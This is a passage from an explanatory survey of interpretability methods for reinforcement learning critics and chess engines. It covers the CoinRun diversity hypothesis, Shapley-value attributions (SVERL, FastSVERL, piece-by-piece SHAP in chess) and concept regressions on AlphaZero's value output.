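The difference between the ends of the table is too large to be noise, but the scoring was subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, because networks that had memorised their levels produced smoother value curves. They stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

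The criterion that effects should make sense can also penalise correct attributions. A network trained on 100 levels appeared to use irrelevant background objects to estimate how many steps remained. Its features scored badly because background objects shouldn't matter, but if the network did recognise levels by these objects, attributing the estimate to them was correct. The scores therefore partly measure whether a network learned the game in a way a person would approve of, which is close to measuring generalisation itself.

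Later evidence is mostly indirect. The most supportive comes from *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the CoinRun study. The researchers trained very small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data built from 10,000 underlying features. The networks stored individual examples when there were few to train on and represented some of the general features when there were many, with messy results in between. Two outside researchers reproduced the main pattern, and one of them found that a general feature emerged once it had appeared about ten times in the data. The diversity hypothesis depends on this mechanism, though these networks had no rewards, images or critics.

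Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found no clear evidence that larger datasets make the units of image classifiers easier to understand (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). They showed people examples of images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine networks and more than 130,000 answers, people were right about 80% of the time when the examples were natural images, with little difference between networks. Training on 400 million images instead of one million brought no clear gain. This is less clearly evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because a million varied photographs may already be diverse enough.

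Shortly before the hypothesis appeared, Dai and colleagues compared robot agents trained with and without randomised colours and textures. Randomisation made the agents' internal representations more robust but also more entangled, meaning that the activations for different groups of inputs overlapped more. Some of the agents also relied on a smaller set of more reliable visual cues, which is closer to what the hypothesis would predict. Hilton and colleagues tried adding visual variety to CoinRun by generating its sprites at random. They hoped this would help with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen unit, but the method still produced only featureless clouds of colour. They suggest that variety may have to be judged by what the task requires, because the network could still solve the game with simple visual shortcuts.

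In a case study in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks on nearly 10,000 playthroughs of CoinRun to predict the reward for a single step, which was 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise. Predicting this reward should require detecting the coin and the agent, though it is not a value estimate. The two main networks had mean squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on held-out data, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. Filan then edited 16 successful steps so that the agent jumped up to a coin above it. The average predicted reward fell from 9.7 to 0.15 in one network and to 0.3 in the other, but random pixels often received predictions as high as those for real successes.

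Filan takes these results as evidence against the assumption that networks represent the human-comprehensible features relevant to their task. A defender of the diversity hypothesis could reply that the networks had no need to learn a general notion of reaching the coin, because CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but always puts the coin at the end. That may be right, but the defender identifies the missing variety only after seeing the failure. It is hard to say in advance which features a given training environment should make interpretable without a precise definition of "level of abstraction", which Hilton and colleagues list among their open problems.

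## Shapley values: dividing a value estimate among the features of a state

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) first states the requirements for a fair division of credit, then uses the division that satisfies them. Lloyd Shapley proposed these requirements in game theory in 1953, for sharing the payoff of a joint effort. Gradient maps and blur maps start from a procedure instead, so readers have to work out afterwards what the brightness means.

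Earlier researchers had run SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, on agents' value functions. Beechey and colleagues object that this work never examined what the Shapley values mean for an agent that acts, and that SHAP treats the features of a state as independent. Their own framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), divides credit among the features that describe a state, such as coordinates or the squares of a board. They extended it in 2025.

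### Averaging over orders of arrival

A cooperative game has a set of players and a rule that gives each subset a worth, the payoff that the subset would achieve without the other players. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. The worth of a group of parties is 1 if they can pass a motion by simple majority, and 0 otherwise.

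Suppose the parties join in a random order. The first party cannot pass the motion alone, the second always completes a majority, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Party C has as much voting power as each of the other two, even though it has only 2 seats.

In general, a player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the worth rises when that player arrives, over all orders of arrival. Grouping the orders by who came earlier gives the usual formula:

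$$\phi_i(w) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[w(C \cup \{i\}) - w(C)\big]$$

Here F is the set of all n players, C is a subset that does not include player i, and w(C) is its worth. The term in brackets is the worth that i adds to C. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i, since those members can arrive in |C|! orders and the players after i in (n − |C| − 1)! orders. With three players, the fraction is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two possible subsets C when i arrives second, and 1/3 when i arrives last.

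### The four axioms

For a value estimate, the players are the features of the state and the axioms say the following:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the difference between the estimate with all features known and the baseline, which is the estimate with none known.
- Linearity: if an estimate is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's contribution to it is the same weighted sum of its contributions to those two.
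- Symmetry: two features receive equal contributions if they add the same amount to every subset that contains neither.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any subset receives zero.

Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all four conditions. The proof starts with a simple game whose value is a fixed amount if every member of some group is present and zero otherwise. Nullity gives players outside the group zero, symmetry makes the members' shares equal, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the fixed amount. Any other game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes its division too.

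Beechey and colleagues write that nullity follows from the other three axioms, but it doesn't follow from them as stated above. Splitting the whole difference equally among all the features, regardless of what each one adds, satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but violates nullity. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three axioms from the 1953 paper, but there efficiency requires the full payoff to go to any group that accounts for all of it, so players who add nothing get nothing. The error doesn't affect SVERL, which assumes all four axioms.

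Linearity is the least obvious axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. They also show that, without linearity, a division could give irrelevant features zero and all the others equal shares.

The invented critic from the first section adds separate terms for keys and distance. If the two features are independent, their Shapley values equal the credits calculated there relative to the average state, +0.3 for keys and +0.2 for distance, whereas the alternative gives each +0.25. Linearity therefore seems desirable for a critic that adds separate effects, though it is harder to justify for one that doesn't. The division doesn't depend entirely on linearity, since Young (1982) derived the same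 result from other axioms in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*.

### The prediction game

A critic needs a whole state as input and has no output for a state of which only one feature is known. To use the formula, one must decide what the critic would predict from every subset of features. Beechey and colleagues do this in what they call the prediction game, where the worth of a subset is the average estimate over visited states that share those feature values:

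$$w_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big] = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,V(s')$$

V is the critic's estimate, and s_C is the values that the features in C take in state s. The probability p^π(s′ | s_C) is the fraction of the agent's visits to states with those values that are visits to s′. The worth of C is V(s) if C contains every feature, and if C is empty it is the baseline, which is the average estimate over the states the agent visits.

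The argument for using an average is that it is the best available guess. Suppose someone sees only the features in C and must guess the critic's estimate by some function g of them. The expected squared error of the guess splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(S) - g(S_C))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(S) - w_S(C))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w_S(C) - g(S_C))^2\big]$$

The first part is the same for every g, because it comes from the features that the guesser can't see. The second part is zero when g equals w, so no other guess does better. For example, if the estimate is 8 half the time and 9 half the time, always guessing 8.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25, while always guessing 8 gives 0.5.

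"Best" here means closest to the critic's estimate rather than the real return, because the aim is to explain the critic. The result depends on squaring the errors; under absolute error, the best guess would be the median.

### The road signs

The self-driving vehicle from the first section passes two junctions on the way to its destination. The sign at the first reads "right, 10 miles" and the sign at the second reads "left, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues give a reward of −1 for each action and +10 for arriving, with no discounting. The vehicle needs two actions from the first junction, so the value there is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. It needs one action from the second, so the value there is 9. The value estimates are assumed to be accurate.

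The vehicle visits each junction once per journey, so the baseline is 8.5. The worth of each subset is then:

| Sign | Both features | Direction only | Distance only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Left, 2 miles | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 |

At the first junction there are two orders to consider. If direction comes first, it lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8 and distance then changes nothing. If distance comes first, it lowers the prediction by 0.5 and direction changes nothing. Averaging the two gives

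$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 8.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 8) = -0.25$$

and the same for distance. At the second junction, each feature receives +0.25 by the same calculation. The contributions add up as efficiency requires, since 8.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 8 and 8.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 9.

The result for distance makes sense, because being far from the goal lowers the expected return. But turning right is no worse than turning left. Direction gets credit only because this vehicle sees a right-pointing sign when it is far away and a left-pointing sign when it is close.

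Either feature alone identifies the junction and therefore the estimate. Hiding the distance would leave the prediction at 8, although the −0.25 next to distance might suggest that it would rise to 8.25. Integrated gradients had the same problem with the redundant buzzsaw detectors in the previous section.

Shapley values can also be the same for features that duplicate each other and features that are informative only together. Suppose four equally common signs cover every combination of left or right with 2 or 10 miles. The estimate is 8 for "right, 10" and "left, 2", and 9 for the other two. The average is 8.5 given any direction alone or any distance alone. At "right, 10", whichever feature is added second therefore gets the full −0.5, and averaging over both orders again gives each feature −0.25. Kumar and colleagues show more generally that if an output is the product of independent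 features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share, even if one is far larger than the rest.

### Where the features differ

Other cases are less symmetric. In a small grid from the 2023 paper, the agent spends equal time in each of four squares, and the best move is always north. That move has a value of 8 from either lower square and 9 from either upper square. In the lower left square, learning the vertical coordinate lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the horizontal coordinate is already known. The vertical coordinate therefore gets the full −0.5 and the horizontal coordinate gets zero.

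A dice game in the 2025 extension shows how Shapley values can add information to a value estimate. The agent holds two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each action the game ends with probability one half, and the agent earns 1 if the dice then total at least 10. The average estimate over visited states is 0.66, and the estimate for a 3 and a 6 is almost the same, at 0.67. Knowing only the 3 would lower the prediction from the average to 0.45, and knowing only the 6 would raise it to 0.90. The Shapley values are −0.22 for the 3 and +0.23 for the 6, so the nearly average estimate combines a bad die with a good one. Across all 36 states, a die has a negative contribution exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

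In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue receives a large negative contribution even though it halves the number of possible codes, because learning that no letter was correct would have left only BB. In SVERL, a feature's contribution depends on how its value compares with the other values it might have had, so useful information can contribute negatively to the estimate.

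These examples are easy to check because the games are small enough to solve. Most of them explain exact values under an optimal policy rather than the output of a trained network. They show that Shapley values give sensible answers about what the features reveal, but they don't test whether Shapley values identify what a neural critic has learned.

Averaging contributions in the prediction game also doesn't show which features matter most overall. The direction feature gets −0.25 at one junction and +0.25 at the other, which average to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's contribution averages zero over the states the agent visits. This is because the worth of any subset, averaged over those states, equals the baseline, so adding a feature doesn't change the average worth. Averaging the absolute values of the contributions would avoid the cancellation.

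### What the axioms leave open

The uniqueness theorem is correct, but it assumes that every subset of features already has a worth. Beechey and colleagues state their axioms before they define this worth, and the axioms would give a single division under any other definition too. The axioms therefore uniquely determine only the final step, in which the worth is divided among the features.

Their own analysis of the vehicle's behaviour shows this. Suppose two vehicles both turn right at the first junction when they can read the whole sign, and turn at random when they can read none of it. The first uses only the direction, while the second can work out the turn from either the direction or the distance. For the probability of turning right, the first vehicle's Shapley values are +0.5 for direction and zero for distance, and the second's are +0.25 for each. The explanations differ only because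 the vehicles behave differently when part of the sign is hidden, which nobody could discover by watching them at fully visible signs.

Averaging value estimates over visited states brings in a further choice, because the baseline depends on how often each state is visited. Suppose two thirds of the vehicle's journeys began at the second junction. The vehicle would then visit that junction three times as often as the first, and the baseline would rise from 8.5 to 8.75. Each feature's contribution at the first junction would change from −0.25 to −0.375, although neither the critic nor the sign had changed. Kumar and colleagues read Shapley values as explaining why an output differs from the average output, and point out that no actual case may have that average. In this example, neither junction has an estimate equal to the original baseline of 8.5.

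A feature's credit also depends on which other features are included as players. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant copy of one feature changes the credit given to the others. If the signs also carried a serial number that identified the junction, each of the three features would get about −0.17 at the first junction. If distance were the only feature, it would get the full −0.5.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several definitions of worth and find that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They trace the problem to the axioms, which apply to the worth rather than to the network. Nullity gives zero to a feature that never changes the worth, but a feature that the network ignores can still change the worth, because knowing it helps identify the agent's state. A critic that used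 only the distance would give the same table for the road signs, and direction would still receive −0.25. Proponents of conditional and marginal replacement disagree about whether it should, and a later section covers that dispute.

They also report a failure of linearity, which is less convincing. In their example, one function uses only the first feature and another uses only the second. They compute each function's attributions with one player, but treat the sum of the functions as a game with two. If both features are players throughout, the contributions add up as linearity requires.

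Adding axioms about the network itself doesn't produce a single answer, because different lists of axioms lead to different methods. One method computes Shapley values by replacing absent features with those of a baseline input. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that it is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms, including that raising a feature never lowers its credit if the output never falls as that feature rises. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a similar list, which replaces that axiom with the requirement that credit be proportional to the features' values whenever the baseline is zero and the output depends only on their sum. For the cube of the sum of two features with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley method gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

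Symmetry is also open to question. According to Kumar and colleagues, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the only allowed order put distance first, distance would receive the whole −0.5 and direction would receive nothing.

None of this is an objection to the Shapley formula as a way of dividing a given worth. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) start from known cases in which exact Shapley values give a feature with no influence on a prediction more importance than the most influential feature. They attribute these failures entirely to the definition of worth, and propose conditions that a worth should meet and new definitions that avoid the known failures. They assume independent features, so correlation can't be the only cause of misleading Shapley values.

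SVERL's choice to average over matching states has a better defence than the four axioms. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that for a model that estimates an expected value, only one way of extending it to subsets of features is consistent with the distribution of the data. A critic estimates the expected return from a state, so requiring this consistency leads to the average over matching states. The resulting explanation describes what each feature reveals about the estimate to someone who knows how often the agent meets each state. Beechey and colleagues say that the choice may depend on the user, and that their values do not reveal causal mechanisms. The prediction game also treats the policy as fixed, so it doesn't show how hiding a feature would change the agent's actions or return.

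Sundararajan and Najmi observe a practical problem with computing the worth. If each feature value in a state occurs nowhere else in the data, any single feature identifies the state, so all features get equal credit whatever the model computes. This happens with the road signs and with almost any state described by precise measurements, such as a robot's joint angles. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data for a ten-feature model of diabetes progression would make all ten attributions identical. Averaging over similar states instead of exact matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the states must be.

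The other obstacle is the number of subsets. A four-by-four Minesweeper board has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, and each subset requires averaging over some of the roughly 175,000 states. Beechey and colleagues describe this as close to the limit for exact calculation. Larger problems require approximations such as those in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

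## Shapley values in practice: faster estimates and chess pieces

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets and the worth of each subset is an average over states. Explaining one position on the small Minesweeper board can take up to 11.5 billion terms. Adding a row of four squares would multiply the number of subsets by 16, and an eight-by-eight board would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets.

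### Sampling over orders

A Shapley value is an average over orders of arrival, so a random sample of orders can estimate it. Beechey and colleagues outline a way to do this for one feature of a state s:

1. Shuffle the features and note which ones come before the feature of interest.
2. Draw a random visited state that matches s on those earlier features and on the feature of interest, and record the critic's estimate.
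3. Draw another that matches s on the earlier features only, and record its estimate.
4. Subtract the second estimate from the first, then repeat the procedure and average the differences.

For example, we can estimate the direction feature's Shapley value at the first road sign, where the value estimate is 8, compared with 9 at the second sign. If distance comes first in the order, both draws must be the first junction, so the difference is 0. If direction comes first, the second draw is equally likely to be either junction, so the difference is 0 or −1. A sample is therefore −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct −0.25. The standard error is about 0.04 after 100 samples and 0.004 after 10,000, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

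Sampling avoids evaluating every subset, but each state needs a separate calculation, and all of them have to be redone if the policy changes. Beechey and colleagues did not test how well sampling performs.

### Training networks to predict Shapley values

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek present FastSVERL, a method that trains two networks to spread the computation over all states.

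The first network learns the worth of each subset of features. It takes a state whose hidden features have been replaced by a placeholder value that never occurs in the game, and it is trained to predict the critic's estimate for the full state. Many states look the same once some features are hidden, so the same input can have different targets. Training on squared error pushes the network's output toward the average of those targets, which is how the prediction game defines the subset's worth.

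The second network takes a full state and outputs one number per feature, φ̂ᵢ(s). Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,C}\Big[\big(w_s(C) - w_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

For a random subset C of the features, the contributions of its members should add up to C's worth minus the baseline. The sampling favours very small and very large subsets. With 16 features, for example, subsets of size 1 are drawn about four times as often as subsets of size 8. A final correction adds the same amount to every feature's contribution so that they all sum to the estimate minus the baseline.

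The correction can be large. At the first road sign, either feature alone lowers the prediction by 0.5, so a perfectly trained network would output −0.5 for each. These sum to −1, but the estimate is only 0.5 below the baseline. Adding 0.25 to each output gives −0.25 for each feature, which is the exact Shapley value. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method gives exact answers if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Real training meets these conditions only approximately.

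They compared the results with exact values in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. Their main test explained outcomes, meaning the return the agent would get if it had to act with features hidden. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for every network involved. Errors for value estimates also settled at low levels, including in a version with 15 features and more than 100,000 states. Errors in the first network carried over to the second.

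A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is large enough to matter here. Returns in the smaller game range from −2 to 1. If an estimate is 0.5 above the baseline and that difference is split evenly among eight features, each contributes only about 0.06. An error close to the bound could reverse the sign of such a contribution.

Beechey and Şimşek did not record computing times, so the evidence on speed is the number of training updates. In grid worlds of various sizes, the number of updates needed rose with the number of states but hardly changed with the number of features. In three larger versions of Mastermind, with 24, 30 and 36 features, the first network needed about a million updates to learn the worths for value estimates, and the second needed 600,000 to 900,000. Exact calculation would take far more computation, since the largest version has at least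 280 billion states and 69 billion subsets of features. After training, one pass through the second network explains any state.

However, nobody can compute exact Shapley values for games this large, so these runs show only that training converges. The final losses reveal little about accuracy, because even perfect networks could have losses above zero. The first network has to make predictions without seeing the hidden features, and the second can't match the worth of every set of features by adding up individual values if features interact.

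Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network with a single sample. To estimate the worth of a subset of features when training the second network, they pick a random visited state that matches the known features and use the critic's estimate there. The target is noisy but correct on average. In the small Mastermind game, this roughly halved total training and removed the errors that the first network had passed on. The method needs other stored states that match the known features exactly, and these are rare when the features are precise measurements.

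### Keeping up with a changing policy

While an agent is learning, its value estimates and how often it visits each state both change, and both affect the Shapley values. FastSVERL can keep training its networks alongside the agent, using the agent's stored experience.

Much of that experience comes from older policies, which visited different states. The ideal correction would weight each state by how much more often the current policy visits it, but those frequencies are unknown. Beechey and Şimşek instead use the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that the older policy gave it. In the small Mastermind game, these weights reduced the error but didn't match training on fresh data. In a small grid world, the raw weights did worse than no weights and helped only after they were rescaled within each batch.

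To test whether explanations could keep pace with a learning agent, they made 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates to the explanation networks for every update to the agent. With 1 or 2 updates, errors rose sharply just as the agent's play improved fastest, but with 10 or 50 they stayed fairly low. The explanations can therefore keep pace, but their networks may need many times more updates than the agent. They are also least reliable during rapid learning, when a developer might most want to consult them.

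### Chess pieces as features

Another way to reduce the computation is to choose a few features that are meaningful to people. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) does this for chess engines' evaluations of positions. It treats each piece as a feature and hides it by removing it from the board, except for the kings, because an engine can't evaluate a position without them. A piece's Shapley value applies to a single position, unlike the average piece values obtained by regression over many positions.

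Engines usually score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with arbitrary large numbers for forced checkmates. Spinnato converts a score s to a probability that White wins:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

An even position, including a certain draw, gives 50%, and an advantage of one pawn gives about 59%.

The scores come from the engine Stockfish after a search through possible moves, with up to five seconds for the original position and 0.1 seconds for each reduced one. The shares therefore explain the evaluation network and the search together. A checkmate several moves ahead can determine a piece's share even if the network's evaluation alone would not have reflected it. Static evaluations, which an engine computes without looking ahead, would be the closest equivalent of a critic's estimate.

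The baseline is the board with only the two kings, which is always a draw, so the shares add up to White's winning probability minus 50%. The method does not average over visited states, so neither the baseline nor the shares depend on how often a position occurs.

In Spinnato's simplest example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's move. Three removable pieces give eight positions, with these winning probabilities for White:

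| White's rooks | Without Black's queen | With Black's queen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.7% |
| e3 only | 98% | 28.3% |
| e4 only | 98.3% | 27.7% |
| Both | 99.7% | 50% |

The queen's share is the weighted average of the four differences between the columns:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1.7 - 50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(28.3 - 98) + \tfrac{1}{6}(27.7 - 98.3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(50 - 99.7) \approx -56$$

By the same calculation, each rook gets +28 percentage points. The shares sum to zero, as they should for an even position. Removing the queen from the full board would raise White's chances by 49.7 points, not 56, and Spinnato warns against treating a piece's share as the effect of removing it.

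The other tests also use individual positions chosen to illustrate familiar themes. In an endgame where a bishop outmanoeuvres a knight, the bishop's share is 36 points and the knight's 26. In another, where the bishop's own pawns restrict it, the knight gets 40 and the bishop 27. A rook with open lines gets 56 points and the opponent's trapped rook 32. These results agree with what a strong player would say, but Spinnato already knew the expected answers when picking the positions. Moving a pawn to free the trapped rook and recomputing its share would have been a stronger test. Spinnato did not study whether the explanations help people learn chess.

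Spinnato also compared two engines on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. With Stockfish, a white rook scored 41 points and Black's queen 30, while with Leela both scored 35. The position has 16 pieces besides the kings, which makes 65,536 possible reduced positions, and the method evaluates at most 10,000 of them. Without error estimates, it is hard to know how much of a five- or six-point difference comes from sampling. Spinnato puts the practical limit at around 14 pieces. The starting position has 30, and evaluating its roughly one billion subsets at 0.1 seconds each would take more than three years.

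### Positions that removal creates

Removing a piece subtracts its strength and can also change how the remaining pieces interact. In the example with two rooks, the rook on e4 stands between Black's queen and White's king, so removing it puts White in check. The check made little difference there, since removing either rook left White with about 28%, but in other positions it can determine the result.

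In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn on f4 stands between White's rook on f3 and Black's king on f7. White has only a 3% chance of winning, and the pawn's share is −16 points, so it hurts its own side. Spinnato explains in a blog post of the same title that White would be giving checkmate if the pawn were gone.

But it is White's turn, and Black's king can't legally be in check on White's move. When the engine rejects such a position, Spinnato's program gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it records a draw. Here, Black gets the move and is already checkmated, so White's chances jump from 3% to about 100%. With nine removable pieces, the comparison between the full board and the board without this pawn has a weight of one ninth, so about −11 of the pawn's −16 points come from a position that could never occur.

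The share has some meaning, because the pawn does block an attack. The pawn could itself open the file by advancing to f5 and capturing on e6 or g6, although Black would have time to respond. But the share depends on an instant, impossible checkmate, so it may not be a good measure of the pawn's harm.

Spinnato defends piece removal as an established tool of chess analysis. The world champion Capablanca recommended simplifying a position to bring out features such as a pawn majority, and later teachers encouraged players to imagine the board without a certain piece. Spinnato accepts that many of the reduced positions can't arise from the game, and presents the shares as teaching aids rather than a guide to choosing moves.

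This is a reasonable defence of removing one piece and asking what changes. It is a weaker defence of Shapley values, which give that comparison a weight of only 1/n and put the remaining weight on comparisons where other pieces are missing too. A teacher who asks what would happen without the f4 pawn wouldn't usually also remove both queens. Reporting the change from removing each piece on its own would be closer to the teaching practice and need far fewer evaluations, though the changes would no longer add up to the total.

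The method also can't give a king any credit, because it keeps both kings fixed. This matters in one game that Spinnato discusses, where the best move is a quiet step by White's king.

### Dividing the difference between two actions

Shapley values for a state's value don't explain why one action is better than another. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore attribute to the input features either the difference in action value between the best action and an alternative, or the difference in value between the states that the two actions lead to. They call the results counterfactual Shapley values.

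In one corner of a small grid, the best action is to move right. The vertical and horizontal coordinates contribute 3.2 and 7.8 to the value after that move, and 3.2 and 5.8 after trying to move up into the wall. Subtracting gives 0 and 2, so the horizontal coordinate gets all the credit for the better move. These differences are easier to understand than the original numbers because what the two actions have in common cancels out. When moving right is compared with moving down, the vertical coordinate gets −1.1 and the horizontal coordinate gets 3.1. The total advantage is again 2, but it is divided differently because moving down takes the agent to a different square.

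Shi and colleagues find the worth of each subset of features by training a separate policy that receives only those features. This requires up to 2ⁿ training runs for n features, and they tested the method only on small problems. For Minesweeper, they merged all the squares with known contents into one feature. Beechey and colleagues considered retraining for their own framework but decided against it, because a policy trained on only part of the state may never converge, and even if it does, it may not reflect what the original agent would do with the other features hidden. The credits from Shi and colleagues' method may therefore describe how useful the features are for learning the task rather than how the original agent's value estimates depend on them.

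## Explaining an engine's evaluation by material, mobility and other human concepts

Spinnato's method produces a new set of shares for every chess position. Another approach is to find one short formula that reproduces an engine's evaluations across all positions, using quantities that chess players already know, such as material, mobility and king safety. If a weighted sum of these quantities gives nearly the same numbers as a network with millions of parameters, then on this view anyone who knows the sum's weights understands the evaluation.

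Chess is a natural place to try this, because for decades engines' evaluations really were formulas of this kind.

### When the formula was the engine

An evaluation function scores a position without looking ahead, and the engine's search compares the scores of positions several moves later. Lai (2015), in *Giraffe*, a thesis about a chess engine that learned its own evaluation, gives the simplest version: count 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and add up both sides. Stockfish's evaluation at the time had nine parts, including these five:

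- Material gives each piece a score, with adjustments for combinations. Two bishops together, for instance, earn more than twice the score of one.
- Mobility rewards pieces for the number of moves they have, in general ignoring squares that less valuable enemy pieces control.
- King safety depends on how many attackers are near the king and how complete its shelter of pawns is.
- Threats penalise undefended pieces and reward defended ones.
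- Space rewards safe empty squares on a player's own side of the board.

Programmers wrote these terms by hand, and a typical engine had hundreds of parameters to tune. Stockfish kept separate middlegame and endgame scores for each term and blended them as the game progressed. If a lead in mobility was worth 40 centipawns in the middlegame and 20 in the endgame, it would be worth 30 halfway between.

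When an engine computes its evaluation by adding terms for human concepts such as material and mobility, an explanation in those concepts has perfect fidelity. If material contributes 100 and mobility 30 to an evaluation of 130, the explanation gives the same terms the engine added, and they account for the full value.

Stockfish 12 introduced a neural network for evaluation, and the developers kept the hand-written terms alongside it but stopped updating them. They hoped the old code might suggest further inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it didn't. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) reposts their note on removing the old evaluation, in which they wrote that it made up about a quarter of the program but had become unimportant for its strength. Stockfish's release notes describe the evaluation as fully neural from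 version 16.1.

Researchers still use the old terms as labels because they turn a vague idea such as king safety into a number for any position. They usually take the terms from Stockfish 8, the engine used for comparison in a well-known book about AlphaZero's style of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses Stockfish 8 so that its results can be related to the book's observations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a study of another chess network, uses it for the same reason. In these studies, "king safety" therefore means king safety as Stockfish 8 scores it, and a grandmaster or another engine might score it differently.

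### Fitting a formula to AlphaZero's value output

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each move and a value estimate v, the expected result of the game for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. During play, a search combines many of these outputs, but McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone.

They approximated v with this formula:

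$$\hat v(s) = \tanh\Big(b + \sum_j w_j\,c_j(s)\Big)$$

Here c_j(s) is the value of concept j in position s, w_j is its weight and b is a constant. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and AlphaZero also uses it as the last step in computing its value output. It makes an advantage count for less when a player is already far ahead. For example, with invented weights of 0.2 for a pawn and 1.9 for a queen, an extra pawn raises the output from 0 to 0.20, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 if the player is already a queen up.

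The team took 100,000 positions from a large archive of human games, removed duplicates, and chose the weights that minimised the average absolute difference between the formula and v. In an earlier version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain that minimising squared differences had systematically underestimated the piece weights. The team repeated the fit for copies of the network saved at different points during a million training steps, and for three separate training runs.

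Their first regression used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, in positions where at least one of these differed. They divided each weight by the pawn's weight and plotted the results over training. After 128,000 steps, the values had settled close to those that chess players commonly use.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports a closely related regression, which predicted the results of AlphaZero's games from the same piece differences. With a pawn worth 1, it valued a knight at 3.05, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5. These values describe how games turned out, so they bear on the value function, while the regression on v describes what the network predicted. Both come out near the textbook values, which is reassuring because a network could in principle overrate a piece that wins few games.

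The second regression used six of Stockfish 8's terms: material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and imbalance. Imbalance scores combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. The team divided each term by its standard deviation, so each weight shows the effect of a typical amount of variation in that term. The weights changed during training as follows:

| Training steps | Weights in the formula |
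|---|---|
| 0 | None differs significantly from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space are the first to differ from zero |
| Past 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility become significant but remain small |
| 32,000 and beyond | King safety, threats and mobility increase substantially |

Imbalance received a minimal weight at 32,000 steps and soon returned to about zero.

This order has some independent support. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and the copy from 32,000 steps had a solid one. The later copy won all 100 games between them. He attributed the next improvement, up to 64,000 steps, mainly to a better understanding of king safety.

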